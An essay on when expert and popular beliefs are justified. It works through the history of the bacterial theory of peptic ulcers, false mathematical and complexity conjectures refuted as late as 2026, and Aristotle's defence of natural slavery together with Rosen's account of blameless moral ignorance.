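A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid, while many patients blamed worry. Doctors now think most ulcers come from infection with a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and aspirin and similar painkillers cause most of the others.

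### Acid, worry and the missing bacteria

Researchers saw bacteria in ulcers as early as 1875, but the first attempts to show that bacteria caused ulcers failed, according to *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021). The American researcher Edward Rosenow thought that streptococci spread to the stomach from infected teeth and tonsils, and he wanted surgeons to remove the source. Other researchers could not reproduce his results.

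The acid theory did better. In 1910 Karl Schwarz summed it up as "no acid, no ulcer". In the 1940s the surgeon Lester Dragstedt began cutting the vagus nerve, which stimulates acid secretion, and his patients' ulcers healed. Worry fitted this theory because the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had shown that the mind can trigger the release of digestive juices. In 1937 two British doctors described an "ulcer type" with a long thin face and an expression of apprehension mixed with defiance. When ulcers became more common among soldiers in the Second World War, stress seemed an obvious explanation.

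In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published a study of stomach biopsies from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy. He found no bacteria and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. But he had used a common tissue stain that shows *H. pylori* poorly, while a silver stain shows it clearly. Freedberg and Barron, who had seen spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, had warned about this in a 1940 paper that Palmer cited. With the wrong stain, a blank slide was almost as likely when the bacteria were present as when they were absent (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and examining 1,180 people instead of ten did not fix that.

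In the 1970s, drug companies introduced medicines that block the stomach's signal to make acid. According to *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, a post on the blog Science-Based Medicine, reducing acid healed over 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent on a placebo. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment and healed again when they resumed it.

These results are excellent evidence that acid helps to cause ulcers, but not that it is the only cause. If a bacterium weakens the stomach's defences and acid then causes the sore, reducing the acid will still let the sore heal. The relapses also fit both theories, because ulcers would return if the stomach always made too much acid or if an infection went untreated. To tell the theories apart, someone had to kill the bacteria and see whether the ulcers stayed away. Until then, gastroenterologists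 had a simple theory that worked and no pressing reason to add bacteria to it.

### From Perth to the consensus of 1994

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in biopsies of inflamed stomachs and confirmed them with a silver stain. *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997) describes how Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined Warren in 1981, and how the next year they studied 100 patients due to have their stomachs examined. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers carried the bacterium. If 60 per cent of such patients carried it whether or not they had ulcers, all 13 would carry it by chance in only about one in 770 studies.

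So the link was almost certainly real, but the bacteria might have settled in stomachs that were already damaged. Doctors had long explained earlier sightings of the bacteria that way. Marshall and Warren themselves wrote that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect.

In July 1984, Marshall drank a beaker of the bacteria in beef broth, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*. He fell ill within days, and an examination showed that the bacteria had colonized his stomach. His experiment was evidence that they cause inflammation, but he took an antibiotic before an ulcer could form.

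The first substantial trial ran from 1985 to 1987. Marshall and his colleagues took 100 patients with both a duodenal ulcer and the infection, and randomly gave them either an acid-reducing drug or bismuth, which acts against the bacteria. Each patient also received either an antibiotic or a placebo. Ten weeks later, ulcers had healed in 92 per cent of the patients who were free of the bacterium and 61 per cent of those who still had it. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the randomly assigned treatments, because patients who cleared the infection might have healed more easily anyway.

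Other trials gave similar results, and in February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held a conference to settle the matter. The conference's statement, *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), recommended antibiotics for every ulcer patient with the infection. Its strongest evidence was that fewer than 10 per cent of patients had another ulcer within a year of treatment. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

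The older theories were partly right. The NIH panel advised doctors to give acid-reducing drugs alongside the antibiotics, and noted that most infected people never get an ulcer, so something besides infection must matter too. Stress may be one factor. In 2015 Susan Levenstein and colleagues reported that highly stressed Danes were about twice as likely as calm ones to develop an ulcer, whether or not they were infected.

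### Was the profession stubborn?

Some of Marshall's colleagues were hostile. In 1983 the Australian Gastroenterological Society turned down his talk, and the *Lancet*'s referees disliked the paper he and Warren published in 1984. In the popular version of this story, though, the whole medical profession laughed at him until he drank the bacteria.

But Thagard, a philosopher who studied the episode closely, says there was still little evidence in the mid-1980s that the bacteria caused ulcers. Even gastroenterologists who found the idea interesting were annoyed to hear speakers push it without careful experiments. Marshall's trial appeared in 1988. By 1989 researchers were publishing more than 100 papers on the bacterium, and the NIH panel endorsed the treatment only six years after the trial. Most specialists therefore seem to have changed their minds about as fast as the trials allowed,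 and their doubts in 1984 were reasonable.

Ordinary practice changed more slowly. Thagard writes that many physicians were still prescribing antacids instead of antibiotics in 1996. They were in much the same position as the doctor who never read Farr's report on the 1866 epidemic.

The Greek authorities can more fairly be called stubborn. John Lykoudis, a general practitioner, began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958 and eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper, and in 1968 a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas.

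It was reasonable not to believe him. He never identified a bacterium, and his notes do not record how each patient fared. He had many grateful patients, but about 30 per cent of ulcers heal on a placebo, so he would have had thousands even if his pill were useless. In 1967 he asked the government to let professors at a state hospital treat 50 patients with his mixture and 50 with the usual drugs. Officials refused, although the doubts about his evidence were a reason to run the trial.

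### The patient and the doctor's word

A gastroenterologist in 1975 could read the trials and look at biopsies, but a patient usually had only the doctor's word. Philosophers call this kind of support *testimony*, and they disagree about when it justifies belief. On one view, which goes back to David Hume, we may believe what people tell us only if we have evidence of our own that such people are usually right. On the other, which goes back to Thomas Reid, being told something is enough by itself to justify believing it, unless we have a special reason to doubt it.

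The patient's belief in the acid theory was justified under both tests. His doctor's advice had presumably worked before, the tablets relieved the pain, and nothing he had heard counted against the theory.

Whether he was as well justified as the specialist is a different question. Suppose that specialists who reach a conclusion of this kind are right 80 per cent of the time, and that a family doctor passes their conclusions on correctly 90 per cent of the time and otherwise says the opposite. The patient ends up with the truth if both are right or if both are wrong:

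0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

So a message usually loses a little support each time someone passes it on. Goldman's point about inference also applies here. Even a messenger who repeats a false conclusion perfectly cannot make it true, so the patient's belief could be no more reliable than its source.

Specialists, like their patients, relied on testimony. Hardly any gastroenterologists repeated Palmer's biopsies. They read his paper and trusted him, as their patients trusted them. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is normal in modern science, where no one person has all the evidence for an important result. But a specialist could have checked Palmer's work by finding out which stain he used and ordering a different one, whereas a patient could not have known that stains mattered.

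Because of this advantage, specialists had a heavier burden when the evidence changed. A specialist who read the trials of the late 1980s no longer had good reason to blame ulcers on stress and acid, but patients had not heard of the trials. PLOS's *Pylori Story #1*, a blog post, cites official figures from 1995 showing that 90 per cent of Americans still blamed ulcers on stress and worry, and that nearly as many had never heard of *H. pylori*. Most of these people were repeating what doctors had once taught, and their belief was still reasonable. Thagard notes, however, that some patients read about the bacterium in newspapers and had to tell their doctors.

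### When agreement counts

If 90 per cent of a population share a belief, that seems to be a reason to accept it. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed that it is, under certain conditions. His jury theorem applies when judges vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has the same probability, greater than one half, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of judges grows.

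With three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

With 101 judges the figure is about 98 per cent. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the theorem works in reverse, and a majority of 101 judges is right about 2 per cent of the time.

How much extra judges help depends on how independent they are. If 100 judges copy the first, their vote is no more reliable than the first judge's. More often, judges are like the forty office workers, who thought for themselves but all saw the same empty hook. Suppose the shared evidence points to the truth 70 per cent of the time, and each judge reads it correctly 75 per cent of the time. Each judge is still right 60 per cent of the time, but extra judges soon stop helping.

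| Number of judges | Majority right: independent | Majority right: same evidence | Majority right: all copy one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% | 60% |

A large group will almost never misread the evidence collectively, but its conclusion can be no more reliable than that evidence. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved a general version of this result in 2004. It fits the gastroenterologists of the 1970s well. Thousands of them agreed that acid caused ulcers. Their agreement was a good sign that they had understood the drug trials, but it could not correct for a stain that hid the bacteria.

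Philosophers have long discussed a similar question about religion. According to the argument from *common consent*, God probably exists, since nearly everyone, everywhere, has believed it. In a 2011 essay, Thomas Kelly accepts that agreement can be evidence, but argues that its strength depends on what best explains the agreement. If people reached a belief separately, its truth may be the best explanation. If they learned it from one another, that explains their agreement whether or not the belief is true. The 90 per cent of Americans who blamed stress for ulcers had mostly heard it from the same tradition, so their number added very little evidence for the belief.

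In 2001 Goldman used Bayes's rule to argue that if a follower would repeat whatever his guru says, his agreement doesn't make the guru more likely to be right. Jennifer Lackey objects that few followers are so passive. Someone who relies on an expert but watches for mistakes, and would stop trusting an expert who made them, adds some support of her own. Doctors who prescribed acid-reducing drugs were followers of this more careful kind, since they saw their patients recover, but the bacterial theory also predicted those recoveries.

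Some of the agreement behind the bacterial theory was more independent. After Marshall spoke at a conference in Brussels in 1983, microbiologists elsewhere looked for the bacterium in their own patients and found it. Because they studied separate patients, a few such laboratories provided stronger evidence than hundreds of doctors citing Palmer.

The NIH panel's 14 members had no stake in either theory and heard from 22 researchers, some of them sceptical. Their agreement was good evidence that the existing trials were sound, though it added no new evidence about ulcers because they all considered the same trials. For a family doctor with no time to read those trials, the panel's verdict was far better testimony than a salesman's leaflet.

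### Settling too early

Reasonable people can also agree too soon. In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of how a community of careful scientists can end up with the worse of two theories. His main example was ulcers.

Each scientist in the model chooses between two methods, such as reducing acid and killing bacteria. One succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent, but nobody knows these rates. In every round a scientist tries the method she currently thinks better 1,000 times, then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. Her opinion of each method consists of two numbers, α and β, which work like remembered successes and failures. After s successes in n new trials, her estimate of the method's success rate is

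(α + s) / (α + β + n)

Suppose she begins with α = 1 and β = 3 for antibiotics, an estimate of 25 per cent, and α = 3 and β = 1 for acid reduction, an estimate of 75 per cent. If acid reduction works 75 per cent of the time, her results will keep confirming that estimate, and she will never try antibiotics, even if they work 80 per cent of the time. Only a colleague who tries them can correct her.

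Zollman gave his simulated scientists random starting opinions, ran the model for 10,000 rounds, and compared groups that shared results in different ways. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results settled on the better method less often than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results. In a fully connected group, everyone sees an unlucky run of results at once and drops the better method, so nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. In a ring, those results spread slowly, and some scientists keep using the better method.

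Stubbornness can also prolong disagreement. A scientist who starts with α = 1,000 and β = 3,000 also estimates 25 per cent. But 800 successes in 1,000 trials raise her estimate only to 36 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the first scientist. When Zollman made his scientists this stubborn, the fully connected groups did best. Groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree at all. He concluded that a community needs disagreement that lasts for a while but not for ever.

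Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that limited contact between scientists helps only when the problem is hard. They ran a simpler version of the model at least 10,000 times for each setting. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time instead of 50.1, and it vanished at 52.5 per cent. With 100 scientists and the original 50.1 per cent, the fully connected group succeeded 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring always succeeded but took an average of 1,977 rounds. They suggest that requiring more data before anyone gives up a theory would prevent early mistakes while still letting scientists see each other's work.

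Ulcers fit the model badly. Healing rates in Marshall's trial differed by 31 percentage points, so doctors who tried both treatments should have noticed the difference even with far fewer patients than the model assumes. Palmer's mistake was also different from those in the model, where bad luck misleads people and more data corrects them. He used the wrong stain, and more slides with that stain would not have corrected the mistake.

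The historical record also fits badly with the claim that Palmer's study turned researchers away from bacteria. Radomski and colleagues searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before the study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. A wider search found that 10 of 2,579 papers on ulcers mentioned bacteria in that decade, and 13 of 3,251 did in the 11 years from 1954. The share was 0.4 per cent in both periods, so Palmer's study can hardly have caused a collapse in interest. The search omitted work in other languages, but it puts the burden of proof on those who say that one famous paper misled the profession. Radomski and colleagues add that it is hard to find any other historical case in which too much communication clearly did this kind of damage.

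Newer models cover other ways a community can go wrong. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2023) find that a community is generally worse at reaching the truth when its scientists prefer, other things being equal, to do what their neighbours do. Conformity also weakens agreement as evidence, because a doctor who prescribes what everyone else prescribes may privately have doubts. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied any better solution they found could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one, because copying the best makes everyone's solutions alike too quickly.

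These models concern what scientists work on as much as what they believe, and a theory can be worth working on even if most scientists doubt it. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, argue that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s because researchers could already answer each of the main objections to it. A gastroenterologist who had read Palmer could reasonably have thought the theory false and still wanted someone to repeat his biopsies with a silver stain.

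## Mathematical conjectures that experts believed and that proved false

Mathematicians form beliefs about *conjectures*, claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and some well-supported conjectures have turned out to be false. New biopsies and drug trials changed doctors' minds about ulcers, but someone with unlimited time could have refuted the false conjectures from what mathematicians already accepted.

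### Evidence without a proof

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, explains why number theorists are almost certain of it. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to about 4 × 10¹⁸. Mathematicians have proved slightly weaker claims, such as Harald Helfgott's 2013 theorem that every odd number from 7 upwards is the sum of three primes. Larger even numbers also tend to split into two primes in more ways. Even numbers above 100,000 seem to have at least 500 ways each, so a drop to none would be very surprising.

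Each of these results is more likely if the conjecture is true than if it is false, so by Bayes's rule each should raise the conjecture's odds. Failed attempts to refute a conjecture also raise its odds, but only to the extent that they were likely to succeed if it were false. Paseau also counts the opinions of other experts as evidence. As with the gastroenterologists, these opinions add less support if the experts all rely on the same evidence.

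Strictly applied, probability theory rules out such odds, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start. The odds make sense only for thinkers with limited time, such as mathematicians. Some theorists still prefer to suspend judgement until there is a proof. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, thinks this is too sceptical because it ignores all other evidence.

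### Two conjectures about running totals

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes. If repeats are counted, 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three primes and 10 = 2 × 5 has two. Up to 10, five numbers have an odd count (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) and five have an even count (1, 4, 6, 9 and 10, since 1 has no primes). Up to 100, the odd group is larger, by 51 to 49. In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya checked the numbers up to 1,500 and found that, from 2 onwards, the even group was never the larger one. The *Pólya conjecture* is that this holds however far the count goes, though Pólya may not have asserted it.

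In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved that the even group must outnumber the odd group at some point, and estimated that this happens near a number with 362 digits. Sherman Lehman found a much smaller counterexample in 1960, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257. The conjecture therefore holds for more than 906 million consecutive numbers before it first fails.

The many confirmed instances were weak evidence because they covered very little of the pattern that determines which group leads. The odd group's lead up to n fluctuates around 0.68√n, which is about 20,600 when n is 906 million. Waves of many different frequencies push it above and below that level, and the even group takes the lead only when many of them happen to line up. Each wave repeats whenever n grows by a fixed factor, and the slowest completes a cycle each time n grows by about 56 per cent. It had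 completed about 16 cycles by 1,500 and only 46 by 906 million, so checking 600,000 times as many numbers less than tripled the number of cycles.

In 1942 the mathematician Albert Ingham showed that the conjecture could be true only if exact whole-number equations linked the frequencies of these waves. Nobody had any reason to expect such equations. This was a rebutting defeater, so a number theorist who knew Ingham's result should have doubted the conjecture even though it held for every number anyone had tested.

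Ingham's result also cast doubt on the *Mertens conjecture*, which concerns a similar total. This total leaves out every number divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 12. Each remaining number counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Thomas Stieltjes in 1885 and Franz Mertens in 1897 proposed that, for n above 1, the total up to n stays between −√n and √n.

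The Mertens conjecture is the claim that for every n above 1, the sum of the Möbius function from 1 to n is smaller than √n in absolute value. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without finding a specific counterexample, and nobody has found one since. In 2016 Greg Hurst computed the sum for every n up to 10¹⁶ and found no exception. Beyond the first few hundred numbers, its absolute value never reached 60 per cent of √n.

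Here too there was reason to expect the conjecture to fail. If the scores behaved like coin tosses, the total would eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √n. But the overshoot would depend on the square root of ln ln n, and ln ln n is 2.9 at 10⁸ and only 3.6 at 10¹⁶, so squaring the range of the search would hardly change it.

### Whether counting instances helps

Alan Baker, a philosopher of mathematics, argued in 2007 that checking instances should not raise anyone's confidence in a claim about all numbers, because there are infinitely many numbers and we can only check small ones, which differ from larger ones. For example, the hundred numbers just above 200 contain far more primes and squares than the hundred just above ten billion, so any sample we can check is biased.

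Baker, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, now rejects this conclusion. He still thinks the sample is biased, but says the bias strengthens the evidence. Suppose we test a claimed limit on human strength by measuring 1,000 professional athletes. If none of them exceeds it, the claim gains more support than it would from 1,000 typical people, because athletes are the most likely to exceed it. Baker thinks small numbers are like the athletes. The numbers up to 1,000 include primes, squares, perfect numbers and unusual combinations of these, while a run of 1,000 much larger numbers may contain no squares. Claims also tend to fail at the extremes. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, has to exclude 2, the smallest even number.

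Baker concludes that if a claim holds for every number up to 1,000, it has substantive support, other things being equal. He suggests that "substantive" could mean enough to make the claim more likely true than false, or enough to make it worth trying to prove. The second, weaker reading fits Pólya's conjecture better. His 1,500 cases were a good reason to look for a proof, just as it was reasonable to pursue the bacterial theory of ulcers before there was enough evidence to believe it.

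Baker's argument also fits his main example, Pólya's conjecture, badly. The conjecture is about a running total, which no single number, however unusual, can change by more than one, so small numbers are not a severe test of it. Baker makes an exception for claims that are clearly more likely to fail among large numbers, such as the claim that no number is a sum of two cubes in three different ways, which first fails at 87,539,319. Pólya's conjecture arguably belongs in this group, though nobody could have known this in 1919.

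Paseau has another reply to people who dismiss evidence from small cases. If every new instance adds some support, and support cannot rise above certainty, then the additions must eventually become tiny. Some finite run of early cases therefore provides almost all the support that instances can ever give. The argument is sound, but it does not establish where that run ends, which was the important question for Pólya's conjecture.

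### Two problems that nobody could speed up

The conjectures refuted in 2026 had been supported mainly by failed attempts to disprove them, not by checked instances. Computer scientists compare methods by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every two of n places in a network. The textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP. The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were that no method could lower the exponents 2 and 3.

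*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses in October 2026 with methods that solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995. Earlier theorists had shown how to convert both problems into a question about which links in a sparse network belong to a triangle, and they took this as evidence that the triangle question was hard. Because of these conversions, a fast method for the triangle question also gave faster methods for 3SUM and APSP. The new method multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers and skips the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries.

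### How firmly theorists believed the hypotheses

Specialists had described the evidence cautiously. In *Matching Triangles and Basing Hardness on an Extremely Popular Conjecture*, Abboud, Vassilevska Williams and Yu (2018) wrote that there was "only circumstantial evidence" for the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses and for the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no method for deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is much faster than trying every combination of true and false values. They relied instead on the safer claim that at least one of the three is true.

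Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, in *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, called that claim "very believable". As their title suggests, they were even more confident in versions of the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses that allow any real numbers, not just integers. The new method refutes those versions too, using a conversion from their paper.

Theorists already knew that 3SUM and APSP both convert into the triangle question, so a single discovery could refute both hypotheses, and one did. Someone who thought each of the three hypotheses 90 per cent likely might have ignored this link, treated them as independent, and put the chance that all are false at one in a thousand. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is now the only one of the three that could still be true.

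Few experts published their odds. The blog post *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) noted how little data there was on experts' odds for problems other than P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The best-known figures come from Ryan Williams, whose method for APSP was the fastest before October. In *NP is Hard* (2018), the theorist Lance Fortnow discussed Williams's estimates, which included an 80 per cent chance that P and NP are different. Fortnow thought the remaining 20 per cent should be close to zero, so two specialists with much the same evidence differed widely. None of the estimates Fortnow discussed was for 3SUM or APSP.

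Theorists could also use a hypothesis without being sure of it. Months before the refutation, Vassilevska Williams co-wrote *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2026), which showed that a certain amount of work is unavoidable if the 3SUM hypothesis is true. That conditional result still stands, and the refutation undermines only the further inference that the work is "likely necessary".

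### What decades of failure were worth

Suppose a theorist began with even odds on the 3SUM hypothesis. What she should have concluded from decades of failed attempts to find a faster method depends on how likely researchers were to find one if it existed.

| Chance of finding a faster method, if one exists | Probability of the hypothesis after decades of failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
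| 10% | 53% |

The first row suits a large speed-up. Many people wanted one, and because so many problems are equivalent to 3SUM or APSP, people working on apparently unrelated questions were in effect looking for it too. The last row is more accurate for a tiny speed-up that needs an obscure ingredient. The new method adapts one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses a 1981 identity of Arnold Schönhage's. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

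In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when certain maps built from polynomials can be reversed. The counterexample was hard to find, but it was only 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* (2026).

There were also signs that 3SUM was easier than it looked. By 2019 researchers had shown that it can be solved with only slightly more than n comparisons of a certain simple kind, ignoring all other work. APSP also becomes easier when only comparisons are counted. Nobody knows of a similar result for the logical problem behind the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a well-informed theorist had reason to trust that hypothesis more than the conjectures about 3SUM and APSP.

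Decades of failure therefore justified the belief that no easy method would solve 3SUM or APSP much faster. They justified at most a moderate leaning towards the hypotheses, because these ruled out even the smallest improvement in the exponent. Most published statements expressed little more confidence than that.

Whether it is generally a good sign that a conjecture has survived experts' attacks depends on how often such conjectures prove true. Fortnow complained in 2018 that people who cite past surprises ignore the far larger number of theorems that turned out as expected, as if earlier lottery winners made one's own ticket likely to win. He was right that the surprises are a selected sample, but his claim that complexity theory had seen no major surprise since the early 1990s is no longer true.

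### Short paths between corners

The third refutation concerns *polytopes*, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that a path of at most n − d edges connects any two corners of a polytope, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so the limit is three edges, which is the distance between opposite corners.

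Samal notes in *Hirsch Conjecture (Solved)* (2007) that mathematicians had verified many special cases of the Hirsch conjecture. But Victor Klee and David Walkup found in 1967 that it fails for shapes that extend to infinity, as Günter Ziegler relates in *Who Solved the Hirsch Conjecture?* (2012). Francisco Santos found a counterexample among bounded polytopes in 2010. In a later counterexample with 20 dimensions and 40 sides, the shortest path between two corners has 21 edges, where the conjecture allowed at most 20.

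Such narrow failures suggested a weaker claim, the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, that the number of edges is always bounded by some fixed power of n. In November 2026 Gil Kalai, who had worked on the problem for decades, reported its refutation in a blog post, "The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False". AI systems found the refutation and also refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses.

There was less evidence for the polynomial version. Nobody had proved a polynomial limit for polytopes in general, and specialists often presented it as an open question. A geometer could reasonably have hoped that it was true, since the known violations of Hirsch's original limit were small, but suspending judgement fitted the evidence better.

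### Whether the believers were nearly right

Believers in the 3SUM hypothesis were almost exactly right, measured by the speed gained. Even ignoring fixed costs, which are enormous, n must reach about 10³⁷⁶ before a method that takes n^1.9992 steps does half the work of one that takes n². For APSP, n must reach about 10⁶⁰². The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so these particular methods will not speed up any real computation.

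The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was also wrong by less than it might have been. In 1992 Kalai and Daniel Kleitman proved an upper bound on path length in which the power of n rises slowly, with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. This bound still holds, so the paths can outgrow every fixed power of n but cannot grow exponentially. Pólya's conjecture also fails by a tiny margin. In the range where it first fails, the even group's lead never exceeds 829 out of more than 906 million numbers.

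A nearly correct conjecture was less useful when theorists needed the exact claim as a premise. For example, they had inferred from the 3SUM hypothesis that no method could find three points on a line among n points in a plane in far fewer than n² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say it is now an open question whether such a method exists. If the true exponent for 3SUM were 1.9992, most of the old conclusion would survive, because a slightly weaker hypothesis would still rule out a large speed-up. But they expect further improvements, and nobody yet has a good reason to believe the exponent will stop at any particular value.

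## Slavery believed to be natural

Aristotle believed that some people are slaves by nature, and he used that belief to defend a practice that ruined lives, whereas mathematicians who believed a false conjecture about prime numbers hurt nobody. Philosophers disagree about whether ignorance of right and wrong excuses people the way ignorance of facts does.

### Aristotle's argument

Aristotle sets out his view in the first book of the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BCE. He calls a slave a living tool, and says that masters would have no use for slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. That explains why masters want slaves, but he also has to show that anyone ought to be one. His argument has roughly four steps:

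1. Wherever parts make up a whole, it is natural for one part to rule and another to obey, and this benefits both. The soul rules the body, and people rule tame animals, which are safer as a result.
2. Some people differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul, because bodily work is the best thing they can do. They can follow another person's reasoning but can't reason for themselves.
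3. Such people are therefore better off with a master.
4. So it is natural and just for them to be slaves.

Aristotle thinks people like those in step 2 obviously exist, but he offers little evidence. He says that nature means to give slaves strong bodies and free men upright ones, then admits that the opposite often happens. He could have pointed out that most slaves he met did manual work on other people's orders. But their masters would have made them do this work even if the slaves reasoned as well as Aristotle, so the likelihood ratio for this observation is close to 1.

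Aristotle also had evidence against his view. Pasion, who died around 370 BCE, began as a slave in an Athenian bank, came to own it and became a citizen. Aristotle could reply that Pasion was never a slave by nature, but some passages in the *Politics* are harder to explain. He writes that the peoples of Asia are intelligent but live in slavery because they lack spirit, although he had defined natural slaves by their inability to reason. He also advises masters to offer all their slaves freedom as a reward, which seems to conflict with his claim that natural slaves are better off with a master.

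### The opponents he knew about

Aristotle reports that some people, whom he doesn't name, rejected slavery altogether. They said that law, not nature, makes one person a slave and another free, and that slavery is unjust because it rests on force. An ancient commentator quotes Alcidamas, an older teacher of rhetoric, as saying that "nature has made no one a slave". Alcidamas was defending the Messenians, Greeks whom Sparta had long held in bondage, so he may not have been thinking of the foreigners who made up most of Athens's slaves.

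Aristotle did not have to change his mind merely because people disagreed with him, since he might have had good reason to think they were wrong. Their argument was a more serious problem. If force makes people slaves, then someone's being a slave is no evidence about his nature, which is an undercutting defeater for any inference from the way slaves live. Aristotle accepted part of the argument, agreeing that war enslaves people who do not deserve it, even people of the noblest birth. He then needed another way to tell natural slaves from unlucky ones, and he had already admitted that he could not do so by their bodies.

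Aristotle had no good reason to think that any particular slave was a slave by nature, and not much reason to think that natural slaves existed at all. An evidentialist should call his belief unjustified. But an Athenian farmer who had never heard the objection was perhaps weakly justified in holding the same belief, in Goldman's sense that he was not to blame for relying on a bad method.

Even if some people had been unable to plan their own lives, it would not follow that anyone had the right to own them. Arpaly's *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"* discusses factual beliefs that people use to defend how they treat others. Many of these beliefs excuse nothing, because the treatment would be wrong even if they were true. Young children can't run their own lives either, and Aristotle concluded in the *Politics* that their father should rule them for their own good, yet he also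 wrote there that a master rules a slave mainly for the master's benefit.

### The Hittite lord

In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), the philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines an ordinary lord among the Hittites, who ruled much of what is now Turkey in the second millennium BCE. The lord buys and sells people, makes them work without pay and splits up families when it suits him. Everyone he knows takes slavery for granted. Rosen thinks it would have taken a moral genius to see that slavery was wrong.

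Rosen argues that the lord is probably not to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes the reasoning, which Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy have also defended:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the ignorance. A pilot who takes off without knowing that a safety lock is still on is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing.
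2. The same is true when the person knows all the facts but doesn't know that the act is wrong.
3. Nobody can simply choose what to believe, so people can be to blame for their ignorance only because of something they did or failed to do earlier, such as not checking.
4. If they didn't know that this earlier lapse was wrong either, step 1 applies to it too, and we have to look further back.
5. The search can end in blame only if it reaches something the person did while consciously believing that it was wrong.

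The lord would be to blame only if he had at some point known that he ought to think harder about slavery and decided not to. He may never have done so. Rosen adds that we could seldom identify such a moment in anyone's life, because someone who acts against their conscience looks much like someone who starts to doubt it when the time comes to act. He therefore concludes that we should rarely be sure that anybody is to blame for anything.

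Rosen's reasoning may excuse Aristotle too, although Aristotle's belief was unjustified. Aristotle raised the objection to slavery himself, and nothing shows that he knew his answer was inadequate. Rosen could blame him only with evidence that he had knowingly avoided the question.

### Ignorance that suits the ignorant

In *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994), Michele Moody-Adams rejects the idea that a culture can make its members unable to see its wrongs. She argues that much moral ignorance is *affected*, meaning that people choose not to know what they could and should know. They avoid asking whether a practice is wrong because they benefit from it.

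The Hittite lord had some reason to ask whether slavery was wrong. Hittite law offered rewards for returning runaway slaves, so he must have known that people took risks to escape. Rosen can accept this, because he agrees that everyone in the ancient world thought being a slave was bad, just as being ill is. He denies only that the lord could easily have realised that owning slaves was wrong. The lord's interest in remaining ignorant is grounds for suspecting that he chose to, but it doesn't prove it.

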